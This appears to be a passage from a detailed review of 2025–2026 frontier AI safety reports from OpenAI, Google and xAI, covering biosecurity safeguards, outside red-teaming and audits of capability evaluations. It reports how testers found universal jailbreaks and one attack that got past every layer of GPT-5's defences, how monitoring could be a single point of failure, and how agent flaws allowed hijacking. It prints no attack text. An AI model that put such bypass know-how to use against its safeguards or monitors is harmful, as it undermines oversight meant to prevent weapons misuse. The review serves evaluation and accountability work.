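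SecureBio judged GPT-5 broadly similar to o3. OpenAI nevertheless treated GPT-5 as High and again called this a precaution. This time it gave a different main reason, which was that the model remained on the cusp of High and OpenAI wanted to be ready for later updates. That is a good reason to install safeguards early, but it does not answer Stein-Perlman's question about o3.

Two other groups of outsiders tested ChatGPT agent's capabilities. Biosecurity and chemistry experts from Signature Science, a company that works on national security and the life sciences, tried to design novel threats using a version without safeguards. OpenAI reports that the model could pull together published work on the subject but gave no significant help beyond existing resources in designing new, feasible and dangerous threats. The experts rated none of the attempts as Critical, which supports OpenAI's claim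 that the agent was below that higher threshold. Their work has little bearing on the High threshold, which concerns novices and known threats. OpenAI does not say how many experts took part or how long they spent.

The other group came closer to the definition of High. Seven specialists in biosafety and biosecurity spent three to five hours each with a helpful-only agent. They rated its answers about as highly as an expert's, but found it less reliable at carrying out tasks itself. They thought it would most help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields. Inexperienced users would still need laboratory skills and judgement, because the agent's mistakes could set even a semi-experienced person back by months. The experts worried more about persistent novices with resources. A precautionary rating fits well with their view that the model might help some novices and would mislead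 others.

SecureBio was only partly independent of OpenAI. It had supplied the questions for OpenAI's own virology test, and its experts had reviewed OpenAI's account of how someone might misuse a model to make a weapon. In *2025 in Review*, Mueller and Donoughe (2026), who lead SecureBio's AI work, report that it also licensed its tests to several leading developers and supplied material for filtering dangerous biology out of their training data. These ties give SecureBio access and expertise, but also a reason to stay on good terms with the companies it assesses. Mueller and Donoughe acknowledge that nobody yet knows how scores on such tests translate into real-world risk. In July 2025 OpenAI published SecureBio's findings in its own report, but SecureBio itself later published its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol.

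### Outside tests of the safeguards

OpenAI protected the agent with several layers of safeguards. It had trained the model to refuse requests for help with weapons and to give only general answers on biology that could be used for good or harm. A fast classifier flagged conversations about biology and passed them to a second, slower model, which checked them against OpenAI's categories of dangerous content and could block an answer. Staff reviewed suspicious accounts and banned offenders. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the slower model caught about 84% of the content it should have caught, so OpenAI needed the other safeguards to help stop what it missed.

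UK AISI tested these defences hardest. It began in May 2025 with o3 and an earlier set of safeguards. Over four rounds, with OpenAI fixing weaknesses between them, it found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI says it patched all seven. But when it published the system card on release day, it had not yet shared the updated system with UK AISI for further testing, and no outsider had reported on the patched version.

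Unlike an ordinary attacker, UK AISI could read the monitoring models' reasoning and the text of OpenAI's biology policy, so it could see why an attempt had failed and adjust the next one. An attacker without that access would probably have needed longer to find the same seven attacks, but might also have more time. Developers give testers extra access so that they can find weaknesses before a patient attacker does.

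The testers also worked from biological queries that OpenAI supplied. This let both sides agree on what counted as a success, but it limited the test to whether the safeguards blocked the information OpenAI had decided to block. If the company had classed some dangerous information as harmless, testers working from its list would not have discovered the error. OpenAI acknowledged that experts disagree about which information should be blocked, and said its policy leaned towards blocking too much.

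FAR.AI tested the agent for 40 hours over two weeks and found three partial vulnerabilities, each of which got past some layers of the defences but not all. It warned that the defences relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and use of tools, and that this monitoring could become a single point of failure. Even so, it thought the agent was more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested in a comparable way.

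FAR.AI's result alone would have made the safeguards look much stronger than UK AISI's result alone. The results probably differ because UK AISI had more time and access. FAR.AI spent 40 hours testing, while UK AISI's collaboration with OpenAI had begun in May, and OpenAI doesn't mention giving FAR.AI access to the monitors' reasoning. A failure to find a universal jailbreak therefore means little unless the developer also states how long the testers had and what they could see.

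OpenAI also recruited 16 people with relevant PhDs from its network of testers. They made 179 submissions, 16 of which exceeded OpenAI's internal limits for biological risk. For each of these, OpenAI either fixed the problem or decided on review that its policy allowed the content. Outsiders cannot tell how many it resolved each way.

Stein-Perlman objected that once OpenAI had fixed the vulnerabilities testers found, readers of its report couldn't tell how hard it was to find another. If UK AISI had needed a day to find the first attack and three weeks to find the seventh, that would be good evidence that few easy attacks were left. If each had taken two days, an eighth would probably have taken two days as well. OpenAI's report gave the number of attacks but not how long each took to find.

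After the release, OpenAI's *Bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got ChatGPT agent to answer ten questions on biology and chemistry. Testing was to start on 29 July, and people had to apply to take part.

OpenAI's remaining argument was that its staff would catch anyone who kept trying. It expected an attacker to need weeks or months of help, and thought that much suspicious activity would lead to a ban. In a two-day trial, its system flagged every active tester for human review, and staff banned them all. But testers who spend their working day attacking a model are easy to notice. Stein-Perlman also doubted that bans would work, because a banned user could open more accounts. OpenAI said it had measures against this but published no test of them.

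No outside test covered the protection of the model's weights against theft. OpenAI's High standard includes security as well as safeguards against misuse, but the company described its security controls briefly and without measurements. Stein-Perlman could not tell whether OpenAI was claiming to meet its own security standard, and thought outsiders could hardly disprove such a claim anyway.

### CAISI and the security of the agent

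CAISI, the US institute, also received prototypes for testing the biological safeguards. OpenAI's report contains no separate finding from this work, so the public does not know whether CAISI found attacks that UK AISI missed.

CAISI's best-documented contribution concerned the agent's security rather than biology. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (12 September 2025), CAISI had early access to the agent and later tested the released product for security flaws. It found two that could have let a sophisticated attacker take control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI first thought that nobody could exploit the flaws, then built a demonstration that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

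This work was useful and its outcome is unusually clear, but it has no bearing on the High determination because the flaws put the agent's own users at risk. It also shows the value of continued testing after release, since early access had helped CAISI understand the system but the flaws were found only later.

### From ChatGPT agent to GPT-5

UK AISI kept working on the biological safeguards through the release of GPT-5 in August. OpenAI's September account describes roughly weekly meetings and more access than the July report mentioned. UK AISI also received helpful-only models, and OpenAI switched off some protections so that testers could examine the others separately. The institute submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In response, OpenAI changed the product, its policy enforcement and the training of its classifiers. OpenAI said tests of the complete product were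 especially useful because they uncovered faults in how the parts were connected.

OpenAI also reported UK AISI's view that the full system had become substantially stronger. Towards the end of testing, a universal attack required sophisticated techniques, and developing one set off so many alerts that an ordinary user would probably have been banned. This partly answers Stein-Perlman, because it suggests that attacks became harder to find, but the answer would be much stronger if it included how many hours it took to find one.

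According to the GPT-5 report, UK AISI had found several ways past the model's own refusals. The monitoring system caught most of them, but one evaded every layer of defence. OpenAI wrote on release day that this attack "is being patched", and argued that anyone developing it would have triggered many alerts and eventually a ban. The company therefore released a model it was treating as High while a known attack could still get past all of its automatic defences, and relied on account bans to protect against it.

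FAR.AI's tests of GPT-5 allow a rare comparison between a developer's account and a tester's own. OpenAI reported that FAR.AI spent 80 hours over one week and found several partial vulnerabilities. It also mentioned a possible attack that got past the monitoring but made the model's answers substantially worse, and said that FAR.AI had found no complete jailbreak with high-quality output. In a newsletter, *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025), FAR.AI agreed that the safeguards were stronger than o3's, but wrote that it had managed to "fully bypass all real-time safeguards" and that OpenAI had mitigated the problem before release.

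Both accounts could be true if the bypass worked but produced poor answers. But a reader of OpenAI's report would conclude that the defences had weakened but held, while a reader of the newsletter would conclude that they had briefly failed. FAR.AI also described the repair more favourably than OpenAI, which wrote that it was still working on some of the weaknesses and would strengthen the system after release.

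FAR.AI's head, Adam Gleave, has described such disagreements as common. He and a co-author complain in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that developers listen to testers but dispute how serious their findings are, set their own timetables for fixes and do not guarantee that they will act. FAR.AI has an interest in presenting its discoveries as important, and OpenAI has an interest in playing them down. The newsletter lists UK AISI among FAR.AI's funders, so the two main outside testers of these safeguards were not entirely separate.

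Larger groups of testers had less success against GPT-5. Participants on a platform run by Gray Swan, a company that organises jailbreaking contests, made 28,367 attempts and submitted 277 high-quality reports of jailbreaks. OpenAI checked a sample of 60 and found that its monitor would have blocked 58 and that the other two were grading errors. OpenAI also hired 19 people with biology PhDs, who produced 46 reports in about 380 hours. OpenAI thought three of these contained information of practical use for a weapon, and the monitor would have blocked those too. These results support the claim that ordinary attackers would struggle, though OpenAI did the grading.

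### The study of novices

OpenAI also tested whether people without a background in biology could get dangerous help from ChatGPT agent with its safeguards on. A vendor recruited contractors trained in other sciences or technical subjects. After at least a day of practice with the agent, each contractor took two 60-minute quizzes with 10 to 15 long written answers. They could use search engines and other ordinary resources for both quizzes, and the agent for only one. The quizzes covered anthrax and the plant toxin abrin.

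| | Without the agent | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Abrin | 44.7% ± 4.3 (38 people) | 50.5% ± 7.9 (48 people) |
| Anthrax | 37.8% ± 7.4 (48 people) | 36.9% ± 9.7 (33 people) |

OpenAI designed the study to detect a large effect, which it set at a Cohen's d of 0.6. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary. The published margins imply a standard deviation of about 23 percentage points on the abrin quiz, so a d of 0.6 would be a gain of roughly 14 points. The actual gain was 5.8 points, or a d of about 0.25.

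OpenAI then tested whether the effect was greater than 0.6 and got p-values of 0.95 for abrin and 0.99 for anthrax. Values so close to 1 strongly suggest that the effects were below 0.6, so the study is reasonable evidence against a large effect in this setting.

The study can't rule out a smaller effect. Within the margins of error, the abrin results are compatible with anything from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 15. For anthrax, the range is from a loss of 13 to a gain of 11. If the agent really raised the average abrin score from 45% to 55%, a study of this size could easily have produced the result OpenAI saw. Average scores also don't show whether anyone came away with a plan that would work, which matters most here.

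The study does not help determine whether the model was above the High threshold, because participants used the product with its safeguards in place. OpenAI presented the quizzes as a test of those safeguards and, unlike Anthropic with Claude Opus 4, reported no similar trial without them.

Even for that purpose, OpenAI relied on the result too heavily. One risk it considered was that someone could gather dangerous information gradually, by asking harmless-looking questions over many sessions. It judged this risk low because the novices had not gained significant uplift. But the novices took an hour-long quiz, and OpenAI's own analysis assumed that an attacker would need weeks or months, so the quiz cannot show what someone could learn by spreading questions over that time. OpenAI repeated the argument in its GPT-5 report without describing a new novice study, so it seems to have applied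 a result from one product to another.

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, described a clear benefit in a different experiment. Non-experts who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with a group that had only the internet. Odds are not the same as probability, so if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, the success rate with the models would have been about 54%. This does not contradict OpenAI's study, because the task was different and UK AISI did not name the models or say whether their safeguards were on. But it makes it harder to treat the modest quiz results as evidence that models give novices little help.

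### Praise for OpenAI, and who reported the government's results

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, welcomed the release. In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, its consultant Nikki Teran praised OpenAI for acting without definitive proof of danger, publishing a detailed report and inviting many outside testers.

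Much of this praise is deserved. OpenAI disclosed that a government institute had broken its safeguards seven times, while Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 two months earlier had contained no findings from its government testers. Stein-Perlman, a much harsher critic, thought OpenAI's work was about as good as Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's and better than every other company's. But Teran relied on OpenAI's description of its own safeguards, and left open how well they would resist jailbreaks and how quickly the company would detect misuse. The government testers had the most evidence on these questions.

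The testers themselves published almost none of it. On the day after OpenAI's September account, UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirmed that the institute had received in-depth access and referred readers to the companies' websites for details. CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), did much the same on 25 September in *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025). Neither contradicted OpenAI, which is some evidence that its account was accurate, since both would have had reason to object to a false description of their work. But the account could be accurate and still leave out the worst results. The two institutes had also evaluated GPT-5's biological and chemical capabilities before its release, and OpenAI's report mentions those tests without giving their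 results.

Keeping jailbreak methods secret is reasonable, because others could use a published one. That does not explain why safer facts are missing, such as how many hours each attack took or whether the repaired system withstood another round. UK AISI's December report gives such times for two leading systems, released six months apart, that the institute attacked with biological requests. Breaking the first took 10 minutes of expert time, and breaking the second took more than seven hours. The institute did not name the systems, so readers cannot tell whether either was ChatGPT agent or GPT-5. It also reported finding universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

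## Google and xAI: late or missing model reports in 2025

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and xAI released Grok 4 in July, both without a model report. Critics of Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent could argue about the test results that Anthropic and OpenAI had published. With Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, the first dispute was about when outsiders would get something to check. Google published a short report after 22 days and its results on dangerous capabilities after 34 days. xAI published its report on Grok 4 after six weeks.

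Google and xAI had both signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, promising to report publicly on their models' capabilities and risks and to explain what part outsiders, such as governments, played in the testing. Google had also promised the White House in 2023 to publish reports on all major releases more powerful than the current state of the art. Nolan and Kahn (2025) quote both sets of pledges in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, and none of the quoted passages sets a deadline.

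### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the meaning of "release"

*Gemini 2.5* (Kavukcuoglu, 2025) announced the model on 25 March as Google's most intelligent. Google labelled it "experimental" and offered it through its developer site and to paying subscribers of the Gemini app. Within days, Google also opened it to all free users, who numbered in the hundreds of millions.

On 2 April, a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The next day Tulsee Doshi, head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that experimental releases were limited and meant for collecting feedback and improving the model. She said Google would publish a model card when it launched the production version, as Harry Booth later recounted in TIME. By this reasoning, the duty to report depends on how finished the product is, regardless of how many people can use it.

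The first card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), appeared on 16 April, when Google was calling the model a "preview". It lists tests under the company's Frontier Safety Framework but gives no results from them. Google promised a report on dangerous capabilities "soon" and a full technical report once the whole 2.5 series was generally available.

Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card "meager". *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reported his two possible explanations, that Google had released the model before it finished testing, or that it had finished but now had a policy of withholding results until every user had access. Google replied that any suggestion that it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate".

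On 28 April, Google expanded the card to 17 pages and included the missing results. The 9 May version, also titled *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card*, reports that the model had reached none of Google's critical capability levels, the company's name for capability thresholds. But the version of the model released in March had reached an alert threshold for help with cyberattacks, an early-warning level that Google sets well below the critical one. The public had therefore been using the model for at least a month before learning that it had reached an alert threshold. Google's summary does not give the dates of the tests, so it does not show which of Bankston's explanations was right.

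In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of a "breach of trust" in an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI UK. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), which now lists 63 signatories, rejects the "experimental" defence, arguing that a model anyone on the internet can use has been deployed in every meaningful sense. The signatories asked Google to adopt that definition of deployment, publish a timeline for future safety reports, and state for each model which governments and other outsiders had tested it and when.

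Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that UK AISI and other third parties had tested Gemini 2.5. It gave TIME the names of three of the other testers, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, which it had left out of the model card. But it acknowledged that UK AISI had received the model only after its release on 25 March.

The meaning of "release" therefore also affects whether UK AISI tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before deployment. It may well have done so if the experimental version did not count as a release, but if that version did count, UK AISI got the model after the public did. The parliamentarians have the better argument, because someone looking for help with an attack could use the experimental version as easily as a finished one. Rate limits would have slowed such a person down, but Google did not offer them as a reason for reporting later.

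The charge of lateness is weaker, since the quoted pledges give no date. OpenAI had also taken 22 days to publish a report on its Deep Research tool that February. PauseAI UK's director, Joseph Miller, told TIME that the group had focused on Google because its AI division is based in London. The commitments give more support to the complaint about outside testers. Google had promised to explain how, "if at all", governments and others took part in assessing its models, yet it did not answer the questions journalists asked in April about UK AISI until the letter came out.

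### Deep Think and the early warning in biology

Google first acknowledged that one of its models might have dangerous biological capability on 1 August 2025, four weeks before the letter. The model was Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which explores several lines of reasoning in parallel. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) describes a level named CBRN Uplift Level 1, which a model reaches if it can help someone with few resources enough to substantially increase their ability to cause a mass-casualty event, compared with using no generative AI.

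Google found that Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for this level, which is a weaker finding than reaching the level itself. The alert is meant to give the company time. If a model stays below the threshold, Google assumes that no model it develops before the next round of tests will reach the critical level. Once a model passes the threshold, Google can no longer assume this and has to look more closely.

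Deep Think had also passed the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks, but after a closer look Google concluded that it had not reached the critical level. In biology, Google wrote that it needed more evaluation to decide and could not rule out that the model had reached the level. It added safeguards in the meantime. This was a precautionary determination much like Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's for ChatGPT agent, although Google presented it as an early warning.

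Google seems to have become stricter within three months. In May it had concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached the same level because the model did not "consistently or completely" help a user through the hardest steps of an attack. Google described Deep Think's answers in almost the same words, but did not treat the weakness as enough to rule out that the model had reached the level.

The main new evidence came from 15 experts, eight internal and seven external, who worked through attack scenarios with Deep Think. They estimated how much it would raise an attacker's chance of success and how much time it would save. They thought it gave substantial uplift over web searches in some parts of an attack, whereas Google had described the uplift from Gemini 2.5 Pro as incremental. Google says it based its finding primarily on this exercise and the model's general capabilities.

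Outsiders had some influence on the determination, but the card gives readers little to check. Google reasonably withheld the details of its scenarios to prevent misuse, but it also left out the experts' estimates and what result would have triggered the alert. It did not name the seven external experts or separate their views from those of its staff, so readers cannot tell whether the outsiders were much more worried than Google's employees.

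Google also gave Deep Think to what it called a small set of independent specialist groups, which used their own methods. It compared their work to an external audit, but named none of the groups and reported only interim results. The groups found that the model showed specific and sometimes actionable technical ability, but also made mistakes that only an expert would notice. Such mistakes matter a good deal for a threshold about people with few resources, who might follow a wrong instruction without realising it.

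Google relied especially on the anonymous groups in chemistry, because it ran no open-ended chemical assessments of its own. In cybersecurity, the groups found the model similar to earlier ones. Their tests for deceptive behaviour were unfinished when Google published the card, and Google used its internal results to conclude that the model had not reached the corresponding critical levels. Comparing the groups' work to an audit therefore overstates it, since readers could not ask them whether Google had summarised their findings fairly, and they had not yet reached final conclusions. The card names SecureBio and the research organisation FutureHouse only as the makers of exams that Google ran itself.

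Google gave even less evidence about its safeguards. It described systems for blocking dangerous answers, monitoring use and disabling abusive accounts, and said that testers had tried to jailbreak the model. It gave no success rates and did not say how many jailbreaks the testers had found. Its argument that the safeguards were sufficient was in an internal safety case, which its Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed before launch. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that UK AISI had found seven universal attacks on OpenAI's safeguards, so Google could have released more without explaining how any attack worked.

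### Grok 4

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. It disclosed the broad outlines of the training, including that it had used more than ten times as much computing power as for the previous version. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*, a news article from the period, notes that xAI had not yet published a model card or described how it built the model.

Eight days after Grok 4's release, xAI had not answered questions about whether a safety report existed (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*). The only information about dangerous capabilities came from Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI. He rejected the claim that xAI had done no safety testing and said it had run "dangerous capability evals", but gave no results.

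Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the lack of reporting "reckless" and said it broke with the practice of other major developers. He wanted to know which tests xAI had run, whether it had run them properly, and whether the results called for additional safeguards. Marks worked for a competitor, but any outside checker would need to ask these questions, and Hendrycks did not answer any of them in his statement.

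xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August. Booth's TIME article at the end of that month still described the report as missing, so either the card had attracted little notice or xAI had posted it later than its date suggests. In it, xAI called Grok 4's "expert-level biology capabilities" its area of highest concern. It had removed the model's safeguards for these tests, and the scores were well above those of human experts.

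| Test | Grok 4 through the API | Grok 4 on the web | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology exam, text questions only | 60% | 71% | 22.1% |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | 47% | 44% | 38.4% |

The virology comparison is rough because the experts' 22.1%, which Anthropic also used for Claude Opus 4, is their average on the exam with images. The gap is so large that this probably makes little difference. The 11-point difference between the two versions of Grok 4, which xAI did not explain, is a bigger problem for an outside tester. Someone who tested only the API version would have underestimated what ordinary website users could get from the model.

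Unlike Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, xAI did not state in its model card whether Grok 4 had reached, or might have reached, a capability threshold. It wrote that high scores showed a greater ability to enable weapons development but not necessarily a greater risk. xAI had installed filters to block help with biological and chemical weapons, and it concluded that Grok 4, with its safeguards, presented a low risk overall. That conclusion depends on the safeguards, because the model had outscored the experts.

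xAI's evidence for the safeguards was that Grok 4 answered at most 1% of harmful requests, even when the request included a jailbreak. Another AI model graded the answers. The requests covered crime in general, and xAI published no separate result for the weapons filters. It also reported on the versions available to customers in August, without saying when it had switched the filters on. Readers therefore cannot tell how well protected Grok 4 was during its first six weeks on sale, which is when Marks was asking.

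The card mentions outside testing of dangerous capabilities only in cybersecurity, not in biology, the area that worried xAI most. An unnamed third party found Grok 4 less capable than a human professional at carrying out a complete cyberattack.

Microsoft, which sells access to Grok 4, gave a less favourable outside judgement. On its catalogue page, *Grok 4*, it warns that in its own evaluations the model was less aligned than others it offers directly, with a higher risk of harmful content and lower scores on safety and jailbreak tests. Microsoft had no commercial reason to exaggerate the faults of a product it was selling. It may have used harder attacks or a different version of the model, so its finding does not prove xAI's 1% figure wrong, but it does make that figure a poor guide to how Grok 4 would behave under someone else's tests.

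### What the companies published next

In November 2025 Google published a separate report on the critical capability levels, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which makes the threshold determination easier to find than it would be in an ordinary model card. By then Google had revised the framework to cover harmful manipulation alongside weapons, cybersecurity and AI research, and treated misalignment in a more exploratory way. Google also kept the "experimental" category that started the dispute in its records for some time, explaining in a footnote to its online index, Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, that Gemini 2.0 Pro "was released as an experimental model only".

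xAI has published cards for later models too. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), from November, describes testing before release that was largely similar to the testing of Grok 4. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April, assesses weapons, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation under a renamed framework.

By August 2026 xAI, now also trading as SpaceXAI, had changed the emphasis of its model cards. According to the introduction to the *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), the card's primary purpose is to detail the model's capabilities and show where it is most useful. The card still has a chapter on biology and chemistry with seven tests, including the virology exam. Its public change list shows that xAI corrected its results on hacking, self-harm and honesty within five days.

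xAI now names many outsiders and prints their scores. Artificial Analysis, Mercor, Vals AI and others ran the tests of coding, office work and legal work, which tell customers how useful the model is. In biology, xAI cites a benchmark from the company LatchBio that measures whether a model refuses disguised dangerous tasks while completing routine ones. xAI reports that Grok 4.6 was the only system to score above 50% on both measures. That is a good result compared with its rivals, but a model could achieve it and still mishandle almost half of the dangerous tasks.

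## Two audits of the model reports of spring 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI decided that its o3 model was below the High threshold in every category. Google decided that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached none of its critical capability levels. Anthropic decided that Claude Sonnet 4 was below its threshold, but treated Claude Opus 4 as possibly over it. Each company published a report on the tests behind its decision. These reports were unusually detailed for their time, so they are a fair test of whether an outsider could check such a decision from the published evidence alone.

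Stein-Perlman (2025) audited the reports in June, in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*. In October, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) did a more formal audit in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, using a checklist for tests in biology and chemistry. Both audits relied on public documents and found that readers could see many of the results but not how the companies had got from the results to their decisions.

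### Scores without a pass mark

Stein-Perlman argued that the companies reported strong scores and then declared their models safe enough without explaining why the scores showed this or which results would have led them to the opposite conclusion. Without this information, a reader cannot tell whether a model was far below a threshold or just below it, or whether any realistic score would have counted as a failure.

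The clearest case was o3 in biology. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) describes four tests.

| Biology test | How o3 did | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Long written questions on five stages of making a weapon | Above 20% at every stage, without refusals | No score given |
| 350 virology questions, multiple choice | 59% | Average of 40% |
| 108 open-ended questions on faulty laboratory protocols | One version beat the median expert, none matched the consensus | Median of 42%, consensus of 54% |
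| Practical know-how that rarely appears in print | Between 63% and 80% | 63% at the 80th percentile, consensus of 80% |

OpenAI wrote that several of its biology tests showed its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help, and that it expected to cross the High threshold soon. It also said that o3 could help experts plan the reproduction of a known threat, but that this added limited risk because experts already know a great deal. It did not explain how a model on the cusp differed from one over the threshold. Stein-Perlman thought the results suggested that o3 had dangerous capabilities, and that they certainly did not rule them out.

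Stein-Perlman slightly overstated the scores by describing o3 as matching or substantially beating the experts on every test after the first. On the protocol questions, the only version that beat the median expert was a helpful-only one with web access, and no version reached the experts' consensus score. OpenAI could have argued that o3 was below High because it still couldn't repair a failed experiment as well as a group of specialists, and readers could then have debated whether that was a good reason. But OpenAI did not make this argument, so readers could only guess which of the four results had mattered.

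Google's biology argument was also hard to check. The company's multiple-choice exams could help clear a model only if it did badly, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than its predecessors on all six. Google therefore relied on specialists, who judged that the model's longer answers did not get a user through every one of the hardest steps. Google published neither those answers nor any grades for them. It also gave no human scores for the exams, so Stein-Perlman could not tell whether Google thought the model was weaker than an expert or safe even if it was stronger.

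In cybersecurity, OpenAI cleared o3 partly because it had not been able to "sufficiently succeed" in professional-level hacking challenges. Given 12 attempts at each challenge, o3 had solved 59%. Stein-Perlman pointed out that OpenAI's research tool, Deep Research, had scored 70% without using the internet, and that OpenAI had not said what score would be sufficient. OpenAI mentions comparing the scores with thresholds set under its Preparedness Framework, but it did not publish those thresholds.

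The conclusion about o3's hacking ability was better supported than this suggests. OpenAI also tested the model on two simulated computer networks, and it failed to complete an attack on either unless OpenAI gave it part of the solution code. In separate tests by Pattern Labs, an outside security company, o3 solved 16 of 19 easy challenges, 7 of 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. Pattern Labs concluded that the model would be of only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. OpenAI was probably right that o3 was not yet very dangerous in this field, but readers still could not tell how much better a later model would have to be before OpenAI changed its conclusion.

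Anthropic was more open, since it published a threshold for many of its tests, but Stein-Perlman found that it mostly did not explain what the thresholds meant. It also changed how it used one test without explaining why. In its Claude Sonnet 3.7 report, Anthropic said that a set of laboratory biology questions was saturated and could no longer help rule out danger. In its Claude 4 report, it wrote that the new models were below the threshold on those questions and did not mention its earlier view. Stein-Perlman accepted that some such changes might be justified, but readers had no way to tell whether they were.

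### How hard the companies tried

A low score is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to get a high one. Stein-Perlman suspected that the companies often had not, and that published scores were substantially below what the models could do.

The main evidence came from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that METR developed. A score of 1 corresponds very roughly to a good human expert's solution, and higher scores are possible. On one subset of the tasks, Anthropic reported 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for Sonnet 3.7. METR had earlier measured 0.51 for Sonnet 3.6 on the same subset. The difference between the two testers' scores for Sonnet 3.6 was ten times as large as the difference between Anthropic's scores for the two models. If METR's figure was the better measure of what Sonnet 3.6 could do, Anthropic's results were very weak evidence of whether Sonnet 3.7 was dangerous.

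Anthropic had warned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's because of differences in infrastructure. Stein-Perlman assumed that the real difference was weaker elicitation, but had been less certain in an earlier post, *New website analyzing AI companies’ model evals*, writing that METR's way of reporting results seemed complicated and that he had not investigated it. Part of the gap could therefore come from how each organisation calculated its score. That would be a less serious fault than poor testing, but readers still could not have told which explanation was right, because Anthropic did not discuss METR's result.

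Google's RE-Bench score for Gemini 2.5 Pro depended heavily on how it was calculated. According to Stein-Perlman, Google first reported about 0.15, then recalculated the score to allow for several attempts and got about 0.72. Google DeepMind's card of 9 May gives the new figure as 0.73 and explains that the company had switched to METR's method. Elsewhere the card still puts the model at roughly 10–30% of expert performance. Both figures can be right, because one describes a typical attempt and the other the best of several. If three attempts score 0, 0.1 and 0.8, their average is 0.3 and their best is 0.8.

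Google still concluded that the model was below its thresholds for AI research, again citing the model's poor median performance compared with experts. This may have been correct, but the score had risen almost fivefold, and outsiders could not tell whether it was now close to the level that would set off Google's alert, because Google had not published that level.

Whether a company should count one attempt or several depends on whether the user can tell which attempt succeeded. A programmer who wants a faster program can ask a model for ten versions and keep the fastest, so the best attempt is a good measure of the model's usefulness. Anthropic had once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries, because a model that succeeds 10% of the time can probably be improved easily. Such a model would pass about 65% of tasks under that rule and 10% with one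 try. In biology, an attacker may not know which answer is right, as Anthropic argued when it averaged Opus 4's answers. Stein-Perlman's argument for several attempts is therefore strong for AI research and hacking, where success is usually easy to verify, and weaker for biological weapons.

Meta provided the most extreme example. It had tested its models on a set of hacking problems, found low scores, and concluded that the models were far from able to disrupt cybersecurity. When other researchers repeated the tests but let the models reason step by step and use tools, the score on one test rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman did not think the models were dangerous, only that Meta's tests could not have shown it if they were. In a later version Meta acknowledged that the lack of tools and reasoning was a limitation, but it used the same method again.

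Stein-Perlman described these examples as cherry-picked, because the public information did not allow a systematic analysis. They show that serious underestimates can happen, but not how common such underestimates were or that better elicitation would have put o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro over a threshold.

Stein-Perlman wanted companies to publish their results, explain how they interpreted them and say what would change their minds, and thought this should be easy. Better elicitation and real accountability would be harder. In the comments below the article, though, Stein-Perlman doubted that even good tests would have much effect on companies' safeguards or release decisions. The Opus 4 case supports that doubt, because Anthropic had largely chosen the model's safeguards before it tested the finished version. The Gemini 2.5 Pro case is evidence against it, because Google said it would test more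 often and speed up its work on safeguards after the model reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks.

### The STREAM checklist

Stein-Perlman's critique was one person's reading, and a company could reply that the critic had picked the weakest passages of its report. A checklist makes that reply harder because the same questions apply to every report. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues published such a checklist, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, in August 2025 after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. They compared its purpose to that of reporting guidelines for clinical trials. STREAM has 28 criteria in six categories.

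| Category | Criteria | Typical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | What danger does the test concern, and what score would suggest that it is present or absent? |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | How many questions were there, in what format, and who graded the answers? |
| Model elicitation | 3 | Which version did the company test, with which safeguards, prompts and tools? |
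| Model performance | 3 | What were the average score and the margin of error? |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How well did people do, and who were they? |
| Results interpretation | 5 | What would have changed the conclusion, and how long did staff have to interpret the results before release? |

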